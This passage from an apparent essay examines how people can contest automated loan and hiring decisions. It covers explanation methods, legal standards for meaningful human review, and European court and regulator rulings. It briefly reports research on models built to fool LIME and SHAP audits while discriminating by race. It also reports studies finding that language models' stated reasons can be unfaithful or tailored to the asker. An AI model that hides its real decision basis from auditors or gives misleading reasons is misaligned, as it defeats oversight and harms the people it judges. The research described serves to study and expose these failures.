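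A second applicant might earn €40,000 and really have missed a payment. His record, score, counterfactual and attribution would be the same as the first applicant's. These methods compute an explanation from the model and the recorded inputs, so two people with identical records get identical explanations, even if one of the records is wrong. A reviewer who has only the file and the explanation has no basis for reversing her refusal and upholding his. For errors of this kind, the explanation cannot by itself make c, the chance of reversing a wrong refusal, higher than f, the chance of reversing a right one.

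### Which decisions are wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what would count as proof that a decision is wrong. They start by distinguishing three decisions about the same person:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve her if she would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ. Here x stands for her true features, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is the threshold that the lender has chosen.
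- The actual decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the lender has on record.

"Normatively" refers only to the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that aim is just. An epistemically correct approval can be normatively wrong, for instance if a borrower with excellent prospects loses her job and cannot repay. Refusing the applicant is epistemically wrong, provided that the lender's score is sound, because her true features earn 610 points. The refusal is also normatively wrong if she would have repaid, which nobody can know.

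Freiesleben and colleagues then rank what a person might be able to establish, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the person can establish | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged whether she would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender misjudged what her true features warrant | Wrong feature values; equally good models that disagree |
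| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about her or someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone with similar features | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels justify reversing her refusal, and the researchers prove that common explanations reach only the bottom two.

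Their example uses a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, trained on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. The tree rejected an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. The counterfactual explanation was that a request for 1,382 would have succeeded, and LIME's explanation also indicated that asking for more money helped. This looks absurd, and many people would take it as proof that the refusal was wrong.

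But the absurdity only shows that the model treats two similar applicants differently. If both deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, and it could be the approval. In the researchers' example, it is. Each person has a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender wants to approve people above 0.5. Its faulty model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75, so it refuses someone at 0.2 and approves the counterfactual neighbour just above 0.25. Both are below 0.5 and should be refused. The person at 0.2 has found an error in the model, but it doesn't make her own refusal wrong.

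LIME can show even less. For someone at 0.6, the same model's estimate falls as x rises, which is the wrong direction, but the model still makes the right decision about everyone within 0.1 of that person.

The third method, anchors, produces rules such as "applicants with a low account balance and a long loan are nearly always refused". A refused applicant might object that her savings should be reason enough to approve her. Again, the conflict shows at most that the model is wrong about someone similar to her.

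All three results depend on the person's intuition being correct, and often it isn't. An 18-year-old and a 17-year-old are very similar, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign the loan. Higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but exceptionally high incomes may be irregular.

### Evidence that does justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision by the lender's own standards: disagreement among equally good models, wrong feature values, and relevant facts that the model ignored.

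Lenders could usually have trained many other models on the same data with about the same accuracy, and such models often give different decisions for the same person. Suppose a lender trains 100 of them, differing only in arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong. In general, the probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about an applicant is at least the share of models that refuse her or the share that approve her, whichever is smaller.

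This evidence is weaker than its place in the table suggests. The bound can never exceed 50%, and it describes the lender's way of building models more than her refusal. If refusal is the right answer, the 70 models that refused her are all correct. The theorem also assumes that her recorded features are accurate. In the toy case, all 100 models would use the same false record of a missed payment and might refuse her unanimously. It would be reasonable to look at the case again because of a 70–30 split, but much less reasonable to treat the split as proof.

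Wrong feature values are far more decisive. The refusal was epistemically wrong if the model is sound, she can prove her true values, and those values change the result. Her case meets the last condition because correcting the record raises her score from 570 to 610. If she had earned €30,000, the correction would have raised it from 550 to 590, and the refusal would stand. She therefore needs to know what the lender recorded and what result the model gives with the corrected value, and a counterfactual about her income includes neither.

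In a case of overruling evidence, she did miss the payment, but only because her bank's systems failed that day. The record is accurate and the score follows the lender's rules, but the score has no input for the cause, even though the cause makes the missed payment a much poorer sign of how she will behave. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts and the document's version history. A model trained on the original inputs cannot weigh such evidence, so the person has to persuade a human. Of the three kinds of evidence, this one depends most on human review.

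They support it with a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, if the probability estimates are perfect. For the number of mistakes, this is true only when the threshold is 50%. Consider a lender that approves people whose chance of repaying is above 55%, and a group who all have a 60% chance. The lender approves everyone and is wrong about 40% of them. New evidence then splits the group into halves with chances of 54% and 66%. The lender refuses the first half and is wrong about 54% of them, and it approves the second half and is wrong about 34%, so it is wrong about 44% overall. More evidence cannot increase the expected total of mistakes if each is weighted by how bad the lender considers it, as long as the threshold reflects those weights. The argument for hearing people out therefore still holds when mistakes are weighted this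 way, but not when it relies on the number of people misjudged.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this. They connect overruling evidence with the right to express a point of view in Article 22(3), and wrong values with recital 71, which calls on organisations to correct inaccuracies and minimise errors. They concede that training extra models and answering every submission would be expensive, and that access to the model could expose trade secrets. They also assume the lender wants to follow its own standards, and don't address what happens when it would rather not find the mistake.

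### Enough to start a review

Huang and Grote set a lower standard, counting a decision as contestable if the person has enough information to trigger a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. They also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. By this standard, a counterfactual such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be all that a rejected applicant needs to contest the decision.

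In most cases, showing that a decision is wrong requires more than an explanation. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs because of personality tests. A counterfactual explanation could have confirmed that he would have got an interview with better test results. He would still have had to show that his illness explained the results and made no difference to his work, which he could do because he had reports from previous jobs. Another applicant with the same explanation but no such reports would have a much weaker case.

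The number of counterfactuals is also a problem. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to test combinations of characteristics as well as each one individually. Five characteristics with two possible values each require 31 counterfactuals.

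Huang and Grote reach the conclusion about data errors that the toy score suggests. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. The right counterfactual would expose the mistake, but she might not receive it. The bank could instead show her the record and ask whether it is correct. For other cases, Huang and Grote mainly propose letting people choose which counterfactuals to test, with help from a caseworker.

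### Explanations that the lender can choose

Attribution methods can disagree about the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between their rankings of the inputs was below 0.5. It argues that many such disagreements are unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. On this view, disagreement is evidence of a fault in a method only when the comparison holds everything else fixed, including the baseline.

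That is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help the applicant much. The Shapley calculation compared her with the average applicant. Suppose the lender instead compares her with the average refused applicant, who earns €30,000, has two missed payments and scores 510. Her income now contributes +20 and her payment record +40. Both calculations are correct, yet her payment record, which includes the false missed payment, counts most against her in the first and most in her favour in the second.

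The explanation for a decision also depends on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. Models that made equivalent predictions could still have different attributions, mainly because they belonged to different model families. A lender choosing between two equally accurate models is therefore also choosing, perhaps without realising it, which reasons to give its customers.

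Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argued that this freedom makes such explanations unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests. A lender facing a complaint might have a reason to choose a misleading explanation, while an engineer looking for a bug has none. Two years earlier, Dylan Slack and colleagues had shown that an organisation could design a model to fool explanation software such as LIME and SHAP. These tools test the model on artificial applicants, who often look different from real ones. A model can be built to recognise the artificial applicants and apply a harmless formula to them, while judging real people by their race. Huang and Grote discuss more recent work that uses the term "explanation hacking" for the selective use of true counterfactuals. This does not require a model designed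 to fool the software, since the statement "with an income of €55,000 you would have been approved" is accurate.

Even when a lender is honest, an applicant may learn nothing from an explanation about how the model treats other people. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if the recipient can learn something from it about other cases that she could not already infer from her own result. The paper proves that this depends on what she already knows about the model. If she knows only that it is a decision tree, which could be of any depth, she learns nothing more about other cases from her SHAP values. For any finite list of other applicants and any set of predictions that such a tree could make about them, some tree makes exactly those predictions and also produces her score and her SHAP values. If she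 knows that the tree is shallow, she can use the same values to rule out some possibilities.

The same is true of counterfactuals. If she knows that the score is linear and that €55,000 is the exact cut-off, she can work out that the extra €15,000 was worth 30 points, or 2 points per €1,000, and that €60,000 would also be enough. If the model could be arbitrarily complex, she can't even be sure that €56,000 would be enough. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative for complex models too, but practical software uses shortcuts that don't guarantee this. More explanations of the same kind don't help, as long as their number is finite.

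These theorems concern what she can conclude about the model with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what she could conclude with high probability. The theorems also don't cover facts about her file. Knowing that the bureau recorded one missed payment is useful to her however complex the model is.

### Legal reasons in place of technical ones

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, thinks that lenders should owe consumers a different kind of explanation, modelled on a court judgment. A judgment sets out the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that connects them, and nobody expects it to describe the judge's brain activity. A court that relies on an expert cannot merely report that the expert has decided the case, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard. Technical output meets the needs of developers,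 he argues, and giving it to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction" in which the bank formally complies and the consumer learns nothing she can use.

He bases this on Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. This is a broad reading, and the wording does not settle whether it is correct. There is stronger evidence that technical explanations confuse people. In earlier work that Górski cites, lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and a similar method were unsure how to interpret it. Legal scholars in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) also found such explanations hard to understand and poorly suited to exercising rights under the GDPR.

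A justification in Górski's sense would probably work well for the applicant, because it has to state the facts of her case. If the lender tells her, "Our policy requires 600 points, and you fell short because the bureau reports one missed payment," she can deny that she missed the payment. American lenders already have a roughly similar duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require specific reasons for refusing credit.

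A justification can be persuasive without giving the real reason for the decision. Górski accepts that people reach decisions in one way and justify them in another. An appeal court can at least test whether a human judge's stated reasons support the result. A lender could write a respectable justification for a refusal that depended on the applicant's postcode, so justifications need some check against the model. Technical methods are one way to provide it.

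Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European law in a 2024 paper, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* They concluded that different areas require different properties and that existing explanation methods do not fully satisfy them, particularly on correctness. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation omits inputs that mattered and whether it stays the same when the input barely changes. They then weighted the properties by how strongly they judged each article of the AI Act to require them.

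SHAP scored highest for Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, with 0.80 out of 1, followed by anchors with 0.68. LIME scored no higher than 3 on any property. DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactuals, got the lowest mark for stability because its results change from one run to the next.

The ranking is a rough guide at best. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, although the researchers revised every one after consulting the literature. They tested robustness by varying the legal weights but not the ratings. They also warn that a high score does not prove compliance. A more basic limitation is that none of the seven properties concerns whether the recorded inputs are true. SHAP could get full marks for faithfulness by accurately reporting how many points the applicant lost for a missed payment, even if she had in fact paid on time.

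### Reasons written by language models

Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of fixed rules to guard against invented facts. Some organisations already use such models to assess people directly, for example by screening job applications, and can ask them for reasons at the same time. These reasons are much easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but they may not reflect what determined the output.

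*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. In its example, a model compares two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and gives the woman a 74% chance of being better qualified. If age or sex affected that figure and the explanation mentions only her problem-solving skills, the explanation is incomplete, and the rejected man would have no way of knowing that it is.

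The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which other models predicted how a language model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. So the explanations contain information about how the model decides, but most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

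*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested explanations closer to those a refused applicant receives. Models had to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, and the researchers checked whether it did. Larger models did better, with each doubling in size associated with a gain of 12 percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no such steady trend among models above a modest level of ability. The two studies measure different things, so both results may be right, but a lender can't assume that a bigger model will give more truthful reasons.

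*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that models are unlikely to have genuine insight into their own workings, that asking for an explanation can change the decision itself, and that models may give whatever reasons the person asking seems to want. It also criticises the tests because a model's output can change when the prompt is altered in ways unrelated to the decision, so both good and poor results are hard to interpret.

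An organisation can test the stated reason. If a language model attributes a refusal to one missed payment, the lender can remove the missed payment from the record, run the case again several times, and see whether the result changes. If it does, the missed payment is at least relevant to the outcome, although the explanation may omit other reasons.

### What simple models and good explanations reveal

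Much of this difficulty disappears if the model is simple enough to read. The applicant can use the lender's formula and her own record to reproduce the 570, notice the missed payment, and calculate that she should have had 610. She doesn't need explanation software, and the lender doesn't have to choose a baseline. Partly for this reason, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop using after-the-fact explanations of opaque models for important decisions.

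Simple models can be more accurate than complex ones, contrary to the usual objection. In the German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree with at most three questions classified about 73% of applicants correctly, compared with about 68% for a tree with up to 16. Approving everyone would have beaten the complex tree, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks. This is one small dataset, and the researchers deliberately let the larger tree grow without limits, so simple models may not always be as accurate. The result still shows that a lender should have to demonstrate what a model's complexity achieves. Górski reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models anyway if they are accurate enough, but use the models' transparency mainly to improve them and not to inform customers.

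When the model is complex, a well-chosen explanation can still show people where to look. A real credit file might contain dozens of entries, too many for a reviewer to verify. In the toy case, an exact rule would be that the lender refuses everyone with at least one missed payment and an income below €55,000. The reviewer can then see that a single mistaken entry about payments would change the result, whereas the file would have to understate the applicant's income by €15,000 to do the same. It therefore makes sense to call the bureau before asking for payslips. The rule doesn't show whether the payment entry is wrong, but the applicant may be able to settle that with one bank statement.

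## Court and regulator rulings on whether a human really decided

A loan applicant cannot tell whether an employee examined her file or just clicked "confirm". Courts and regulators have a better chance of finding out, because they can ask the organisation who handled the case, what that person knew and what they were free to change. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so the applicant's right to demand a review afterwards often depends on whether a person really made the decision. Organisations therefore have a reason to claim that a human decided.

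### The regulators' test

The standard test comes from guidelines, usually called WP251, that the EU's national data protection authorities adopted in final form on 6 February 2018. The authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. Oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the system only makes a recommendation, and a person takes other factors into account before deciding, the decision falls outside Article 22.

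"Competence" could mean the power to change a decision or the ability to judge it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), uses the word to mean the power and lists the ability separately, under training. A prison officer who merely enforces a judge's parole decision lacks the power to change it, whatever he thinks of the algorithm that predicted the prisoner's risk of reoffending. A person with the power to overrule an automated diagnosis might still need to be a specialist in the relevant field to dispute it.

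The AEPD adds two conditions that concern the employer more than the reviewer. The reviewer must be independent, which an organisation can undermine by limiting how many outputs its staff may dispute or by penalising them for disputing any. The reviewer must also have the means to do the job, including time. A reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a working day has to read 21 pages a minute, so their involvement counts for little even if they are well qualified.

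The AEPD also counts information among the means reviewers need. Reviewers must be able to find out everything that shaped the automated decision, including the person's data, how the organisation collected it, what the model implicitly relies on, what context it left out, and its limits. In the applicant's case, a lender's employee would need to be able to find out that the score included a missed payment and that the credit bureau supplied that entry.

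Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar position in 2019. It said that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) applies this approach to the phrase "meaningful human involvement" in the new British statute. The person involved must be able to influence the outcome, have discretion to alter it, consider the relevant data, and have enough training to understand "the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". They must meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are insufficient because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The involvement must also come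 before the organisation applies the decision, and designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count.

This guidance is still a draft, which the ICO published for consultation on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is final. The ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November.

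### When the credit score is already the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a major German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy to withhold the factors it used and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether a score could itself be an automated decision.

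In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit bureau's score is itself a solely automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It also reasoned that, otherwise, the bureau would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the bureau arrived at it.

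The bureau may therefore owe the loan applicant a human review even if an employee of the lender signed the refusal. That could help her considerably, because the false missed payment is in the bureau's records and the lender's reviewer may see only the score. If the bureau relies on a statute instead of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) does not apply, but the CJEU held in the same judgment that the statute must still provide at least human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a way to challenge the decision.

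The SCHUFA judgment offers little evidence about reviewers, though, because the judges did not examine any loan officer's work. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that they took the facts from the referring court. Another credit bureau could argue that its customers rely less heavily on scores. To rebut this, an applicant would need to know how often lenders approve people with low scores, and only the lenders have those figures. The judges also did not decide whether OQ's score was wrong. SCHUFA told them it had already deleted the score.

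### Uber's fraud team in Kraków

The Amsterdam courts did look at reviewers' work, and they reached opposite conclusions about the same team. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* (2021), a summary of the first judgment. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud. Specialised staff then investigated, it said, using internal protocols and their own experience, and it closed an account only if two of them agreed.

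In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found "meaningful human intervention" on the basis of Uber's explanation and rejected the drivers' claim, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, a note by the law firm De Clercq.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. It held that the human intervention had not been "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the trade publication TaxiPoint. Uber's staff had made the decisions remotely from an office in Kraków, without giving the drivers a chance to be heard. Uber had also not made clear what qualifications and level of knowledge these employees had. The court therefore considered the dismissals solely automated, even though two people had approved each one.

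The two courts differed mainly in how much proof they expected from Uber. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted to know what the employees could contribute to it. Requiring two employees to agree adds no protection if both defer to the software, because they will always agree.

Neither court based its finding on figures for how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged. The team could have described its protocols in the same way whether it cleared half of those drivers or none. The appeal court's finding concerned how Uber had made its decisions. It doesn't mean that the four drivers were innocent, because a symbolic review can still reach a correct result.

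In a third ruling, in February 2021, the district court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver because Uber had dismissed them solely by automated means. According to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*, the court gave judgment by default, and Uber said when the ruling became public in April that it had only just learned of the case. The judges never heard Uber's account of its review, so the ruling is poor evidence of what the reviewers did.

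### How the finding affected the right to an explanation

The Court of Appeal decided two cases on the same day, one against Uber and one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted to know how algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that they were committing fraud. According to Metikoš (2023), whose Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* covers all three judgments, the court granted most of these requests. The companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court said secrecy could not justify withholding everything, because disclosing only part of the information would protect the companies well enough.

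But the court granted this right only for solely automated decisions, and it refused one driver's request. Metikoš considers the restriction defensible but thinks the wording of Article 15 does not require it. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

The restriction makes human involvement even more useful to a company. If Uber had convinced the court that its fraud team really decided, the drivers would have lost the protection of Article 22 and their right under Article 15 to learn how the software had assessed them. A human whose involvement only just counts as meaningful could leave a driver worse off than no human at all, because the driver could inspect neither the human's judgement nor the software output it relied on.

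The drivers won their case, but Uber did not explain its decisions to them promptly. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023)). The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, complained that they had been fighting for information about their dismissals for several years, in a statement quoted by their union, ADCU, in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

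### The €825 million fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber over decisions in which no human took part, the largest penalty in this area. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, whom the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme represented before the French regulator (CNIL). The AP took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

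The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the violation to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

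Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). In Reuters coverage reproduced in *Netherlands* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026), the company also argued that suspensions are usually brief and that it never automates permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton instead reports that Uber "no longer" automates permanent deactivation, which would not contradict a finding about 2018 to 2022. The argument that suspensions are brief may be stronger, because Article 22 requires a legal or similarly significant effect, and the courts may have to decide how many days without income are enough.

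Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. A fine of that size gives companies a strong reason to have a person review the software's decisions before they affect drivers. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. But a company could respond by hiring people like the Kraków team, and the AP's findings do not address how good their review would have to be. The appeal court's judgment is more useful on that question, although it involved only a handful of drivers and much less money.

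### Reviews that authorities accepted

Some organisations have convinced regulators that their staff really do decide. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a survey of European rulings, describes two decisions by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. In January 2021 it found that the Spanish bank Caixabank was not making solely automated decisions when it profiled customers, because its employees used their own judgement in individual credit and pricing decisions. The bank still had to pay €6 million because it had not told customers enough about the profiles or obtained valid consent. In 2022 the AEPD accepted the dating app Grindr's content moderation process, in which employees analysed automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts.

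Mike doubts that the Grindr decision would be as straightforward today. If moderators handle very large numbers of items, a regulator should ask whether they have guidelines for interpreting the signals and a real opportunity to disagree. The same doubt applies to Caixabank, because employees can exercise judgement, as the AEPD found they did, without catching the bank's mistakes. As Mike describes them, neither decision involved comparing outcomes with and without the employees.

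The legal scholar Claudio Sarra, whom Mike cites, would require the organisation to prove that a person intervened in the individual decision in a way that would have altered the outcome. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation is sensible because it has the records. But the standard is too strict if taken literally. A reviewer who opens the file, calls the credit bureau, confirms that the applicant missed the payment and upholds the refusal has reviewed the decision properly without altering the outcome. A better test would be whether the review could have changed the outcome.

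### Cases that never reach a court

These rulings over-represent organised groups with serious losses, so counting them cannot show whether most human review in Europe is symbolic. The Uber and Ola drivers had support from a union, and the French drivers had support from a human rights organisation. Someone refused a €5,000 loan rarely has either. That person may not suspect that the employee who signed the refusal letter did nothing else, so rubber-stamping that looks convincing from outside is less likely to lead to a complaint. On the other hand, people whose reviewers corrected the mistake have no reason to sue. It is unclear whether the rulings make review look worse or better than it is.

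The ICO avoided part of this problem by approaching employers itself, speaking to about 30 of them about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as supporting human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

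Thirty employers are not a representative sample, and "likely" is weaker than a formal finding against any one of them. But their misunderstanding suggests that review can be merely symbolic without bad faith. A recruiter who interviews only the candidates at the top of a ranked list may sincerely believe that she makes the decisions, even though the software has decided the outcome for the applicants she never looks at.

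### Whether the reviewer must understand the system

In May 2021, the Portuguese data protection authority ruled on a university's plan to use software that would watch students through their webcams during exams and calculate how likely each one was to be cheating. Professors would then decide whether to investigate, so the university argued that humans still made the decision. The authority disagreed because the professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores and no criteria for their decisions, which could lead them to routinely accept the system's results.

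The authority was only predicting how professors would behave, but its reasoning is persuasive. A professor who sees a score of 80% without knowing what the software counts as suspicious can't tell whether the student was reading hidden notes or looking away to think. Following the score is then the easiest decision to defend. She needs to know what raises the score and how often innocent students receive a high one, but not how the software was programmed.

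Mike draws a broader principle from this case: a reviewer who cannot interpret the output, or has no authority to depart from it, is equivalent to no human at all. Mike considers that the SCHUFA judgment confirmed this principle, but that reads too much into SCHUFA, because the judges never discussed what a reviewer must understand. The Amsterdam appeal court's ruling offers better support, because the court held against Uber its failure to say what its employees knew. But the court also criticised Uber for not hearing the drivers, so it is unclear whether poor knowledge alone would have been enough.

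None of these authorities has held that a review fails solely because the reviewer could not find out why the system produced its output. The guidance goes further than the rulings, particularly the AEPD's list of what reviewers must be able to know and the ICO's reference to the system's logic. But the ICO's draft is inconsistent. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the part about reviews that people request after a decision, requires reviewers to understand the system's "outputs, limitations, and risks". This list is very similar to the ICO's other list but omits "logic", possibly by oversight. If the final version also omits it, an employee who answers a complaint could know less about the system than one who approves refusals before they are issued, even though the person complaining is the one who disputes the system's reasons.

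This matters because of the uninformed reviewer discussed earlier, who in effect reverses refusals at random. He has and uses the authority to change decisions, and he may have access to the whole file. A regulator that checks whether he influences results will find that he does, and only a close examination of his competence would reveal the problem. Rulings on procedure can identify reviewers who have no chance of correcting mistakes, but they cannot show whether the others do correct them, because they are not based on error rates.

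### The duty to inquire in English law

English administrative law gives courts a more direct way to examine what the reviewer knew, at least when a public body made the decision. An official must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to decide properly. The usual authority for this principle is a case reported in 1977 about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. In 1976 the education secretary had ordered the newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him.

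Lawyers now apply *Tameside* to algorithms. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision-making*, a law firm's advice to councils, cites the case and warns about decisions based on inputs that the authority does not fully understand and cannot easily question. An authority may struggle to defend the result if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from, or whether they are relevant and of good quality.

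Suppose a council officer stops somebody's housing support because a tool rates the claim as high-risk. Under Article 22 or its British successor, the parties would argue about whether the officer was meaningfully involved. Under *Tameside*, the claimant can accept that the officer made the decision and ask whether she knew what the rating measures, which records it used, and how often it is wrong. If she never asked, the decision may be unlawful because a human made it without adequate information. A council that insists its officer was involved, in order to escape the rules on automation, would make this argument easier to bring.

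The duty has limits. *Tameside* did not involve software, so applying it to algorithms requires an argument by analogy. Judges generally let officials decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable official would have thought the inquiries sufficient. An officer who had read a short summary of the tool's accuracy might satisfy them. If the claimant wins, the court normally sends the case back to the council, which can make proper inquiries and stop the support again. The duty binds only public bodies, so a person refused credit by a private lender cannot rely on it.

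## Court rulings on what has to be explained, and to whom

Under the duty to inquire, claimants can ask what a public official knew. In the EU, people turned down by a private company can ask it for its reasons. The leading case on what the company must tell them is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a €10-a-month phone contract.

### The refused phone contract

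An Austrian mobile operator refused to give a woman known as CK a new contract or extend her old one because her creditworthiness was too low according to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The appeal court noted that the agency had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand her score.

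That ruling was final, but the agency gave CK no further information after losing, according to Vienna's administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). The city council, which was responsible for enforcement, rejected CK's application because it ruled that the agency had already told her enough. She challenged the council in the administrative court, which had to specify what the agency must do and appointed an expert to advise it.

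According to the expert, the agency should give CK the personal data it had used, the formula behind her score, the value it had assigned to each of her characteristics, and the ranges within which that value stays the same. From these ranges she could learn, for example, at what age her score would have changed. The agency should also disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

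The Vienna court wanted CK to be able to check the agency's explanation because it thought the agency's information was highly likely to be false. The agency had told her that her credit rating was very good, yet the operator had refused her because of the agency's assessment. The court argued that the right to an explanation is useless if companies can give false explanations undetected.

### What the Court of Justice required

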